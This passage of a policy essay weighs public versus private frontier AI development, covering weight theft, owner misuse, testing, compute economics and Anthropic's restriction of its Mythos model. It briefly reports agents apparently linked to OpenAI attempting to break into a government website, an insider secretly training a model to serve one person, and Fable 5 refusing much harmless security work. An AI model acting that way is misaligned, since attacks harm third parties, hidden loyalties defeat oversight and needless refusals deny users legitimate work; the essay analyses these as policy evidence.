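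Commercial incentives probably mattered more for disclosure. Booth reports that no American law covered the security of internal use. California and New York require large developers to disclose a safety incident only if it risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's law, says the legislature's version would have covered the July attack, but that lobbying by OpenAI and others weakened it. A public developer would have less money at stake in such a law, but it might keep an embarrassing incident secret on national security grounds.

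### Stolen weights, and the tools the NSA lost

A laboratory that only does research could keep its model's weights in one data centre, so it would have fewer places to guard than a company that has to run its model in many data centres to serve customers all over the world. Governments also know more about foreign spies than companies do. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a finding by RAND, an American research organisation, that developers may be unable to stop determined states from stealing weights without government help.

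Forethought adds that a single project would have fewer security systems to defend, but would have more people and buildings to protect if it grew large enough. Foreign governments would also have more reason to steal the one model that mattered, and might start trying earlier. Forethought can't say which effect would be larger. A government could also help several private developers improve their security, so better security doesn't depend entirely on who owns the developer.

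The US National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications, shows that an organisation with nothing to sell can still fail badly at keeping secrets. The agency collects flaws in common software and builds hacking tools that exploit them. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing some of these tools. In April 2017 it released EternalBlue, a tool for breaking into computers running Microsoft Windows. The *Washington Post* reported that the NSA had used EternalBlue for more than five years before telling Microsoft about the flaw. Microsoft released a fix a month before EternalBlue was published, but many organisations hadn't installed it.

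On 12 May 2017 a program called WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, locking their files and demanding payment. It disrupted at least 80 of the 236 hospital and health trusts in England, according to Britain's National Audit Office. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. In June, Russian military hackers used EternalBlue along with other tools in NotPetya, an attack on Ukraine that spread worldwide and stopped work at the shipping company Maersk. The White House put the damage at more than $10 billion. The US government has never publicly said who took the tools.

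The NSA had no launch dates to meet and a strong reason to keep EternalBlue, its tool for exploiting a flaw in Windows, secret. It still lost the tool, and other governments used it in damaging attacks. Stealing and using a frontier model would be harder in some ways, because the weights are an enormous file that is difficult to copy unnoticed, and running them takes expensive computers. But recovering from the theft would also be harder. Microsoft could patch Windows, but no equivalent patch would protect people from a stolen model, and if the thief published the weights, the loss would be permanent.

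Using a secret tool can also reveal it to others. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a hacking group linked to China had used versions of NSA tools at least a year before the Shadow Brokers released the most important ones. Symantec thought the group might have observed an attack and reconstructed the tools from it. A state that used a secret model in operations abroad would likewise give its targets something to study.

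### Misuse by the owner

A company's executives could misuse a model, but a government also has an army and a police force, and it might use a powerful model to track opponents or plan a crackdown. Forethought's worst case is that a small group uses the most advanced AI to take permanent control of a country. It thinks a single project would make this easier, because nobody else in the West would have a comparable model and the project wouldn't need to sell its best one to keep up with competitors. Someone inside could also train the model to secretly serve one person, and fewer independent experts would be able to discover it.

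Public bodies are subject to forms of oversight that companies lack, including elected legislatures, public audits and freedom-of-information laws. But these work poorly on secret programmes, and a frontier project would probably be secret. A government could require the project to share its models or submit to outside checks, but Forethought points out that the government could later drop the requirement. A company that shares its models to survive in a market can't stop so easily.

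Much of this danger comes from the monopoly rather than from public ownership. A state laboratory operating alongside private developers would add to the government's power, but people outside the government would still have strong models and the skill to examine the state's models.

### Fewer people to find the faults

Customers find faults partly because there are so many customers. If a dangerous fault appears in one conversation in a million, a team that runs 10,000 test conversations has about a 1% chance of seeing it, while ten million customer conversations would contain it about ten times on average. Customers also use more languages and bring stranger problems than any test team would think to test.

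Selling a model also lets researchers study it without the developer's permission. Cheng and colleagues could measure flattery in 11 leading models because those models were available to outsiders. If a public developer had kept such a model to itself, independent evidence of its flattery might not exist.

With this kind of scrutiny, people may suffer from a fault before anyone reports it, and some faults never produce a complaint. The scrutiny also covers only models that customers can use, so no ChatGPT subscriber could have found the problem with OpenAI's research model in July. The outside help in that case came from a victim, Hugging Face, which announced the attack before OpenAI knew about it. In September Transluce, an organisation that investigates AI behaviour, reported that agents apparently linked to OpenAI had tried to break into a US Education Department website. OpenAI had not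 confirmed this when TechSpot reported it, and the department found no sign that the attempt had affected its systems.

Selected testers could partly replace customers. If a fault appears in one in a million ordinary conversations, but experts who suspect where it lies can trigger it in one in a thousand, they will see it about ten times in 10,000 conversations. Customers would need ten million conversations to see it as often. Testers can also examine a model before release, read its reasoning and test for dangers that no honest customer would look for. For catastrophic risks, a few dozen good testers with deep access are probably more useful than a million customers. Testers are a weaker substitute for customers when nobody has thought of the fault.

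The value of outside testers also depends on who sets their terms. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI by three people. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood about 1,300 agent transcripts, and their report states that, except where it notes otherwise, the company removed nothing important to their conclusions. But OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, although the first message on the board dated from 12 May. A public developer could give its testers wider access, but if it also chose them, cleared them for secret work and decided what they could publish, they could not easily replace outsiders who need nobody's permission.

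## Would dropping products slow or speed the growth of capabilities?

A developer that stopped serving customers would free up many chips. If it used them for research, it might reach dangerous capabilities sooner than the company it replaced, leaving testers, safety researchers and lawmakers less time to prepare. If it lost its funding along with its customers, its capabilities would grow more slowly, giving everyone more time unless a foreign rival took the lead. Supporters of public control disagree about which outcome they want. Schneier and Sanders hope to end the rival training runs, while Brundage's project would eventually scale AI well beyond human ability.

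### What products take away from research

Developers use the same kind of chips to serve customers and to run experiments, and they rarely publish how they divide them. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, roughly $5 billion of it on research and training and $2 billion on running models for users. The split may be very different now that many customers pay for agents, which use far more computing than a chat does.

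A simple formula gives an idea of how much the users' share matters. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses one in which

software progress is proportional to *L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45

where *L* is research labour and *C* the computing power available for research. Software progress means better algorithms and training methods, which get more out of the same chips. If OpenAI had moved all its chips to research in 2024, *C* would have risen by 40% and software progress by about 16%. A developer that spends half its computing on users would double *C* by dropping them, and its software progress would speed up by about 37%. The gain is smaller than the increase in chips because the same researchers would have to think of experiments to fill them.

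Products also take up staff time. OpenAI, for example, postponed work on autonomous agents during its "code red" to improve ChatGPT. If dropping products let a developer move enough engineers into research to raise its research labour by 20%, the formula gives about another 11%.

How products affect a lab's choice of research is harder to measure. A team with a launch in three months will prefer an improvement it can finish by then, even if a riskier idea would matter more in the long run. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who left in 2024 to start a company without products, argued in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that his bigger rivals had less of an advantage in research than you would expect from their budgets. He said they used so much of their computing to serve users, employed many engineers and salespeople, and devoted much of their research to product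 features. Jerry Tworek, a research executive who left OpenAI in January 2026, said he wanted to explore kinds of research that were hard to do there.

People who leave to start or join a rival have reason to describe their old employer this way. But their accounts fit what OpenAI told its staff during the code red, and imply that a laboratory without products could move faster.

Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on controlling future models with Sutskever, complained instead that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." He wrote this when he resigned in May 2024, adding that his team had struggled to get computing power. If products also crowd out safety research, dropping them could help it, depending on who gets the freed chips. Researchers working on capabilities would want them too.

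### What products bring in

Customers pay more than it costs to run the models they use. In 2024, OpenAI took in about $3.7 billion in revenue and spent $2 billion on computing to run models for users. Without products, it would have been about $1.7 billion worse off, before counting what it would have saved on salespeople and other staff. It could have moved the chips it already had to research at once, but it would soon have had less money to buy new ones.

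Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes a feedback loop in which revenue pays for more computing power, which improves the models and brings in more revenue. By his figures, which exclude Google's Gemini, frontier companies' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. Public budgets almost never grow that fast. A public developer that started with as much computing power as a company would therefore probably fall behind within a few years if the companies' sales kept growing at such rates.

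Investors still paid for most of OpenAI's research in 2024. Revenue left over after the cost of serving customers would have covered only about a third of the $5 billion research bill. In 2026, OpenAI raised another $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, according to International Business Times' *Investors Will Have To Wait For OpenAI's Blockbuster IPO* (2026). The valuation was about 17 times the company's annualised revenue in November, so investors were mostly paying for sales they expected in the future.

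Some of the money may depend less on products than this suggests. Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, said in the summer of 2026 that the core reason for the industry's capital spending was recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better versions of itself. As 鲍 reports in *谷歌DeepMind高管：AI千亿资本支出是人类史上最大科学赌注*, Sekhon admitted that AI revenue could not yet support the spending and warned of a possible gap before it could. Google can wait because its advertising and other businesses are so profitable. But its shareholders expect self-improving AI to make money eventually, presumably through something Google sells.

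Products also give developers data, because customers bring long, messy tasks that researchers would not have thought of and their corrections show where a model fails. This data probably matters less for capabilities than it used to, since much recent progress comes from training on tasks that a computer can check, such as programs and mathematical proofs. Developers can create those tasks without customers. A public developer could also collect data from civil servants who used its models.

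The effect on the whole industry depends on how many developers drop their products. If only one did, most of its customers would switch to its competitors. The competitors would then have more to spend on research, and capabilities might grow about as fast as before. If a national monopoly stopped selling, domestic customers could turn only to foreign developers or downloadable models, so much of the country's private funding for frontier research would disappear.

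### What a government would have to pay

A developer might spend half its computing budget on research and half on serving users. If a government took it over, dropped the products and kept paying the full budget, software progress would be about 37% faster under the formula. If the government paid only half the old budget, research would have as much computing as before and progress would not change. At a quarter of the old budget, progress would be about 27% slower. Progress would therefore slow only if the government cut the computing budget by more than the share that had served users.

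The biggest companies now spend amounts that few governments would match:

| Spending | Amount |
|---|---|
| Capital spending planned by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta for 2026 | About $740 billion |
| The Apollo programme's peak share of US output, applied to 2026 | About $128 billion a year |
| Money OpenAI raised in 2026 | $122 billion |
| Proposed European public developer | €30–35 billion over three years |

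The European figure comes from Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, in *CERN for AI*, a proposal from the think tank now called the Centre for Future Generations. They wanted the European Union to build its own frontier models, with trustworthy AI as the core mission. At an assumed $1.15 to the euro, the four American companies will spend as much in less than three weeks as the project's budget for three years. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because much of the companies' spending is on data centres that they rent out or use for ordinary services. But a comparison of chips alone also favours the companies. Reddel and Pataki, in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, estimated that the project would need about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips" to compete by 2026. According to Juijn and colleagues, Google had ordered 400,000 of them by the time they wrote, as well as millions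 of chips of its own design.

Reddel and Pataki also write that the project would have to earn revenue to pay dividends to the participating countries and companies. It would sell models and applications and put some of the proceeds back into research. They say that its main goal should always be trustworthy AI, but a project that relies on sales to pay its shareholders again has a commercial incentive, even if a weaker one. Their plan shows how hard it is to fund frontier research without a product.

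Governments have occasionally spent far more. Deborah Stine of the US Congressional Research Service calculated in 2009 that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each cost about 0.4% of US national output in its most expensive year. US output is now roughly $32 trillion a year, so the same share would be about $128 billion. The four companies' capital spending equals about 2.3% of US output, nearly six times that share, though they don't spend all of it in the United States.

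One year of spending at the Apollo share would pay for the European project at least three times over. It could probably also fund a leading developer of OpenAI's present size with no customers. A government would need about $95 billion to replace OpenAI's revenue of roughly $50 billion a year and cover the $45 billion it expects to burn, or somewhat less if it saved the cost of serving users. The budget would also let that developer do more research than it does now.

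A public developer would find it harder to keep up as the industry grows. Anthropic's multiyear computing commitments of about $750 billion equal almost six years of spending at the Apollo share. NASA's budget peaked in 1966, three years before the first Moon landing. A public developer could likewise get a large sum in a year when people are anxious and much less a few years later, so it might speed up at first and then slow down.

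### Safe Superintelligence and other developers that put off products

Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, is the clearest attempt to do frontier research without selling products in the meantime. He founded it in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. It promised one goal and one product, a safe superintelligence, and said it would "scale in peace" without rushing to beat competitors' test scores. *Ilya新模型要来了？* (机器之心, 2026) describes this plan and the two quiet years that followed. In 2025 investors valued the company at $32 billion, although it had no revenue.

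By July 2026 Safe Superintelligence had raised more than $7 billion but had not released a notable model or research paper, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). That month it announced an investment from the chipmaker Nvidia and a deal for about ten times as much computing power. Sutskever said the company now had research worth scaling up. In late August one of its investors said a first model was due within days, but the company had announced nothing.

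So investors will pay for research without products, but far less than they pay for research with them. OpenAI raised about 17 times as much in 2026 alone as Safe Superintelligence had raised in two years. OpenAI's size and record explain some of that difference, but it still suggests that a private laboratory can't stay at the frontier for long without products if progress depends on very large amounts of computing.

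The company hasn't escaped commercial pressure either. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reports estimates that some investors were pressing Sutskever for progress towards a launch. They had given the company time but still wanted a product eventually. A government might never want one, so in that respect the company is a poor guide to a public developer.

Globes reports speculation that the company's first model can update its own weights as it reads new material, which today's leading models cannot do, but adds that it isn't at all certain the company has built a safer AI. Much of the speculation comes from investors who want others to be excited, so it deserves little weight until people can test the model. If it is true, a laboratory with safety in its name and about 50 employees used its freedom from products to make an advance in capabilities that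 its much larger rivals had missed. The advance would also create a significant new safety problem, because a model that keeps changing after its tests could behave differently from the one the testers saw.

DeepMind was in a similar position for most of the 2010s, but with a richer patron. Google bought it in 2014 and covered its losses, and in 2019 its owner waived £1.1 billion of its debt. DeepMind sold almost nothing to the public, yet it built the first program to beat a top professional at the board game Go and then solved much of the problem of predicting protein shapes. Google was slower with general-purpose chatbots, even though its researchers had invented the transformer, the design that nearly all of them use. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI group in 2023 and assigned the combined laboratory to work on Gemini. Google had largely caught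 up within two years. This suggests that products direct research towards what customers want, which in this case was a general-purpose model. A laboratory without customers might have advanced just as quickly in another, possibly less dangerous, direction.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek also started with a patron, the hedge fund of its founder, Liang Wenfeng. Liang said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but that it was short of advanced chips. DeepSeek sold access to its models very cheaply and put research ahead of revenue, and in January 2025 its R1 model came close to OpenAI's best released reasoning model on many tests. But others had already shown that its approach could work, and OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling OpenAI's models. DeepSeek is therefore better evidence that a developer can follow the frontier without much revenue than that it can lead.

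### When AI does the research

All these developers relied on human researchers. If AI takes over much of their work, a developer may need customers less, since it could make progress with the models and chips it already has. People disagree about whether this is happening yet.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR examined internal data for eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews. Its main measurement, reported in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), was a combined score on many benchmarks, which had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration.

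The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times under other reasonable analyses of the data, and falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement of that evidence.

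A month earlier, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) had reached a different conclusion about the company, finding "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI had automated some parts of the work. Then in late November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

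These statements can all be true. The two companies may use AI differently, and if Anthropic is ahead, that would explain METR's lower figure for the industry as a whole. AI could also be doing a great deal of Google's research without raising the overall pace, because each new improvement takes more work to find than the last. The companies' motives differ too, since a company has reason to be modest about self-improvement in a safety report but not in an interview about a new product line. METR's finding deserves more weight because outsiders made it, but it covers only one company and mostly tasks with clear answers.

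If overall progress doubled, researchers' work would have sped up by much more. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, roughly estimates how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models improve because developers use more computing in training and find better methods. If only the methods come faster, they have to come two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding methods takes both labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that speed-up, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times because the easy ideas run out sooner. Anthropic's staff estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times.

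Tadepalli objects that this gives AI too much of the credit. When researchers get faster, they have more ideas to test, so a sensible company buys more computing for experiments, which produces some of the acceleration. Counting that computing separately brings AI's share below 50%. METR is confident that faster growth in training computing doesn't explain the acceleration, but experiments are a separate use of chips. The objection is partly about how to assign credit, since on Tadepalli's account AI is the reason for buying the extra chips. But the company still has to pay for them. If he is right, speeding up researchers makes a large computing budget more useful, and customers remain an important source of that budget.

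But the chips that customers use also become more valuable for research. In the earlier example, a developer that dropped its users doubled its computing for experiments and gained 37%, because its human researchers stayed the same. If AI did all the research, the developer could use the freed chips to run twice as many AI researchers as well as twice as many experiments. Both *L* and *C* would then double, and so would software progress. This is an upper limit, since twice as many researchers seldom do twice as much useful work, and people still do part of the research at every developer. The gain from dropping customers gets closer to that limit as AI does more of the research.

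The timing also suggests that dropping products would speed up capabilities at first. A government that took over a developer would get its chips along with its models, and could move the chips from serving customers to research within weeks. The lost revenue would start to slow research only when the chips grew old or competitors bought many more. Over ten years, the lost revenue would probably matter most. But Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, and on that timescale the freed chips would matter much more. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, although Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that conclusion too. If Google's October finding describes the industry better, there is more time and the lost revenue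 matters more.

A company could also drop its products. Once its models did most of its research, it might earn more in the long run by keeping its chips for that research than by using them to serve customers, as long as investors were willing to wait. AI-assisted research could therefore make profit depend less on products, even if the company's owners stayed the same.

Warnings about this kind of acceleration may also come late. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. A public developer that moved all its chips to research would have even less time to notice that its models had crossed such a threshold and to respond.

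Tadepalli concludes that his result supports rules that restrict computing for research. Dropping products would instead free more computing for capabilities research unless the government limited how much could be used that way. It could give the rest to safety research, as Leike wanted at OpenAI, or buy fewer chips. Either choice would slow the growth of capabilities, but a government could also impose such a limit on a private company that kept selling products.

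## Could a state developer keep a powerful model to itself?

A public developer would eventually finish a model that looked too dangerous to release. Supporters of a national monopoly say it could keep the model to itself because it would have no sales to lose and no domestic rival. They are right about the commercial pressure, but people also want powerful models for reasons unrelated to the developer's income.

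A minister could refuse all requests for access to a powerful state model, but would have to keep refusing for as long as the model stayed dangerous. Citizens would have paid for the model, and patients might ask why a system that could speed up medical research was sitting unused. Companies would want it to compete with foreign firms, and under a state monopoly they would have no other domestic supplier. Other government agencies would want it for work such as protecting the electricity grid and spying. Allied governments would argue that they face the same enemies and need the same defences.

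The government might also keep a model from the public while using it heavily itself, which would leave the risks of internal use and of misuse by the government. So it matters whether "withholding" means that nobody uses the model or that only officials do.

### Anthropic restricts Mythos

The best recent evidence comes from a private company. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that in a few weeks the model had found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

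Attackers could have used Mythos Preview in the same way, so Anthropic gave it only to 11 launch partners, such as Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to just over 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Both groups were meant to find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the public, though it hoped to release models of the same class once it had better safeguards.

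Anthropic still planned to earn some income from the model. After an initial $100 million in free usage, it planned to charge $25 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes selective access as a way to make money from a model's hacking abilities while keeping them from attackers. Restricting access in this way costs a company much less than keeping the model entirely to itself.

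A small group of people in a private online forum gained access to Mythos without permission on the day of the announcement, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*.

### Who asked for it

O'Donoghue reports in *UK banks seek access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* that Barclays, Lloyds and NatWest were among the British banks that wanted access to the model in April. On 16 April an Anthropic executive said that British financial institutions would have it within a week (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week*, 2026).

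American agencies wanted Mythos too, even though the Pentagon was fighting Anthropic in court. An official quoted in Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) said the Department of Energy was worried about Chinese attacks on the electricity grid. The Treasury had similar concerns about the financial system. The National Security Agency was already using the model.

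At the end of April, Anthropic proposed giving about 70 more organisations access to the model, which would have brought the total to roughly 120. The White House objected because it was worried about misuse and feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve so many users without slowing down the government's own work. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). The worry about computing power gave officials who used the model a reason to keep other users out that was unrelated to its danger, and they would have the same reason if the government owned it.

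European governments had no access to Mythos when the euro area's finance ministers discussed it on 4 May. The Next Web's *Europe's finance chiefs want Mythos access to defend their banks* reports that Germany's central bank had already urged the European Union to demand access, because banks could not otherwise test their systems against an attacker with such a model. The Swiss financial regulator disagreed, warning that immediate, broad access could endanger Swiss banks because their security teams might not be able to cope with everything the model found.

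In late May British banks still lacked access to Anthropic's Mythos model. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said that Anthropic was willing to share it but that access was caught up in a process with the American administration (Reuters' *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model, BoE's Bailey says* (2026)).

The restriction loosened on 2 June, when Anthropic announced access for about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, after several weeks of discussions with partners and the US government. This brought the total to about 200, far more than the 120 that the White House had opposed five weeks earlier. One reason for urgency, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), was that the company expected many other developers to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months.

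### Nineteen days without Fable

On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released two new models. Mythos 5 went to a small number of trusted organisations, and Fable 5, the same underlying model with much stronger safeguards, went to the public.

The timing is a little awkward for Anthropic, which had written only a week earlier that no developer it knew of, itself included, had yet built the safeguards needed for a general release of Mythos-level abilities. The two statements are compatible, because Fable 5 refused most cybersecurity work, including a lot of harmless work, and so avoided the hard problem of telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that the company had doubled the number of people working on the safeguards in the month before the launch. But *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026)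 points out that the company had also just filed confidentially for its stock market listing. Nothing shows that the listing hurried the release, though it gave the company an obvious reason to release the model.

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a government order to stop any foreign national from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone.

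Officials had learned of a reported way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that weaker models already on the market could do the same things, and that applying this standard to every company would halt almost all new releases. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, reports that some early testers, including Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos, kept access to the older Mythos Preview despite the shutdown, but the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, did not.

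Two days later a group of security experts published an open letter asking the government to lift the order. It soon had 126 signatories, including 21 chief executives, according to SC Media. They argued that defenders needed the best tools to fix flaws before attackers found them, and that Chinese models anyone could download were only months behind. They also called Mythos-class models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at this work.

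Critics found the letter inconsistent. Davi Ottenheimer, a security specialist who also opposed the order, objected that some of the people now playing down Mythos had earlier described it as a threat. Zack Korman, a start-up founder, pointed out that Anthropic's own restrictions already kept Mythos from most defenders. Anthropic had more reason to restrict the model if it was unusually dangerous, but that would also make the government's alarm easier to understand.

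Access came back in stages:

| Date in 2026 | Who got what |
|---|---|
| 26 June | The government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifted its controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 1 July | Anthropic made Fable 5 public again, with an added safeguard |
| 21 August | Anthropic let business customers have Mythos 5 scan their code, without using the model directly |
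| 10 September | The European Commission confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 |
| 6 October | Security professionals could apply for three levels of access to several models, including Mythos 5.1 |

US allies waited longest for access to Mythos. In mid-July, most of the British banks with access were local branches of American banks, as Harriet Rees, a government adviser, told Seers in *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call*. When ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, got Mythos 5, Anthropic had a newer version that it had not given the agency, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

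### What ownership would have added

Anthropic showed that a private developer can withhold its best model, at least for a few months and while it has other models to sell.

The government stopped the use of two Anthropic models within hours, though it owned no part of the company. It probably relied on a 2018 export law that lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a licence, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The department had often used this power to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but never so broadly. OpenAI also had to release GPT-5.6 in stages that summer because of government concerns, and the Commerce Department can still withdraw access to Anthropic's models (Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*).

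Export law was poorly suited to this because it was written for goods and information that cross a border, and Fable's weights never left American servers. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) argues that nobody has settled what counts as an export when foreigners use a model over the internet. A law written for the purpose could set out when the government may block a release and what evidence it needs. Anthropic asked for such a law in its statement objecting to the order.

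State ownership would have made the decision less public. Anthropic published its objection the same evening, and the experts' letter followed within two days. If the developer had been a government agency, its director would probably have obeyed without a public statement, and outsiders might never have heard that the model existed. That secrecy would have made it easier to keep withholding the model, but it would also have prevented critics from pointing out that other models could do the same things.

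Public ownership would not have removed the demand for Mythos, since most of those who pressed for access wanted to protect banks, power grids and government networks. If a state laboratory had owned Mythos, the Department of Energy would have had just as much reason to fear an attack on the grid, and it could have asked a fellow agency for access instead of a company that the Pentagon had blacklisted. A state laboratory that served dozens of agencies would have users to satisfy, as a company does, even if none of them paid.

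A monopoly might even have increased the pressure from allies. *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026) reports that the EU could use a rival cybersecurity model from OpenAI while it waited for Mythos. With only one American developer, it would have had no American alternative. But a state developer could resist foreign regulators more easily. The European Commission said that from August 2026 it could use its powers under EU law to obtain access to Mythos if necessary (IAPP). The Commission could threaten a company that wants to sell in Europe, but it would have little leverage over a US government agency that doesn't.

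The episode was also too short to give much idea of what would happen if a government withheld a model for five years. The public waited nine weeks for a version of Mythos, and then went without Fable for 19 days. Over five years, demand might fade as other models caught up, or it might grow each time a hospital suffered an attack that the model could have prevented. Anthropic could also be patient partly because it expected to find a way to sell the model soon.

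### How long governments have withheld other technologies

Governments have kept useful technologies to themselves for much longer than this. The first three cases in the table are American and the last is British.

| What the government withheld | Who pressed for it | How long it lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons information, from Britain | The British government | 12 years, 1946–1958 | Britain built its own bombs, and the Soviet Union launched Sputnik |
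| Nuclear reactors, from private companies | Electricity and chemical companies, and later President Eisenhower | 8 years, 1946–1954 | A new law, as other countries began building power reactors |
| Accurate satellite positioning, from civilians | Civilian agencies, transport operators and equipment makers | 10 years, 1990–2000, with a break during the Gulf War | Civilians found ways around the limit, and the military found a substitute for it |
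| Public-key cryptography, from everyone | Nobody, because it was secret | 24 years, 1973–1997 | Other researchers had invented it independently |

These periods support the claim that a state can say no for years. They are less encouraging about what it gains by doing so.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 came close to creating the kind of national monopoly that some people now propose for AI. It gave a new Atomic Energy Commission ownership of the country's fissile material and the plants that made it, and cut off nearly all sharing with other countries. This shocked Britain, which had sent scientists to the wartime bomb project. Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed in 1944 to keep working together after the war. Churchill's successor, Clement Attlee, protested to President Truman without success, and in January 1947 a few ministers secretly decided to build a British bomb.

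The United States relaxed the ban slightly in 1948, partly to get a larger share of the Belgian Congo's uranium, which it had been dividing with Britain. Allies have some similar leverage over AI. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* notes that Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea control important steps in making advanced chips. Despite the 1948 change, full nuclear cooperation resumed only in 1958, after Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb. American secrecy had lasted 12 years without stopping either Britain or the Soviet Union from building nuclear weapons, and Britain had spent heavily to repeat work its own scientists had helped do.

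Something similar may be starting with AI. Rees told Reuters that the lack of access to Mythos showed Britain urgently needed to build its own models, and the German Marshall Fund expects the shutdown to strengthen the case for European ones. A government that withholds a model from its allies may therefore bring more developers into the race, though most allies would find a frontier model very expensive to build.

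American companies entered nuclear energy before Britain received its information. From 1951 the Atomic Energy Commission let some of them study its reactor designs, and they wanted to own reactors themselves. Eisenhower also wanted to show the world a peaceful use of the atom while the Soviet Union and Britain were building nuclear power stations. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let companies own reactors under licence, but many hesitated until the government offered subsidies and, in 1957, limited their liability for accidents. So politicians did at least as much as customers to move the technology out of the government monopoly.

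The government never gave private owners the atomic bomb, and few of them wanted one. It could release the useful products separately. In August 1946 it began sending radioactive isotopes from its reactor at Oak Ridge to hospitals and laboratories, which could then treat patients and do research without a reactor of their own. Anthropic opened a similar service in August 2026. Customers receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs but cannot instruct the model to write an attack, according to *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). A state developer could run such a service too. It would suit narrow tasks such as scanning code better than open-ended ones, because a scientist who doesn't yet know what to ask for needs to work with the model directly.

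The US military shared the Global Positioning System (GPS) with civilians but withheld its full accuracy. It launched the first satellite in 1978 and planned an accurate signal for itself and a cruder one for civilians. In 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, killing 269 people, and President Reagan promised that civilian aircraft everywhere would be able to use GPS once it was ready. The civilian signal turned out to be more accurate than the military had intended, so from March 1990 the military deliberately added errors that could put a civilian receiver off by up to about 100 metres.

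Users soon learned to correct the errors with a receiver at a precisely known location, which can measure the error in the signal and broadcast a correction to other receivers nearby. The US Coast Guard built a network of such stations for ships, so the government was paying both to add the errors and to remove them. The military also undermined its own policy during the Gulf War by switching the errors off, because many American troops had only civilian receivers.

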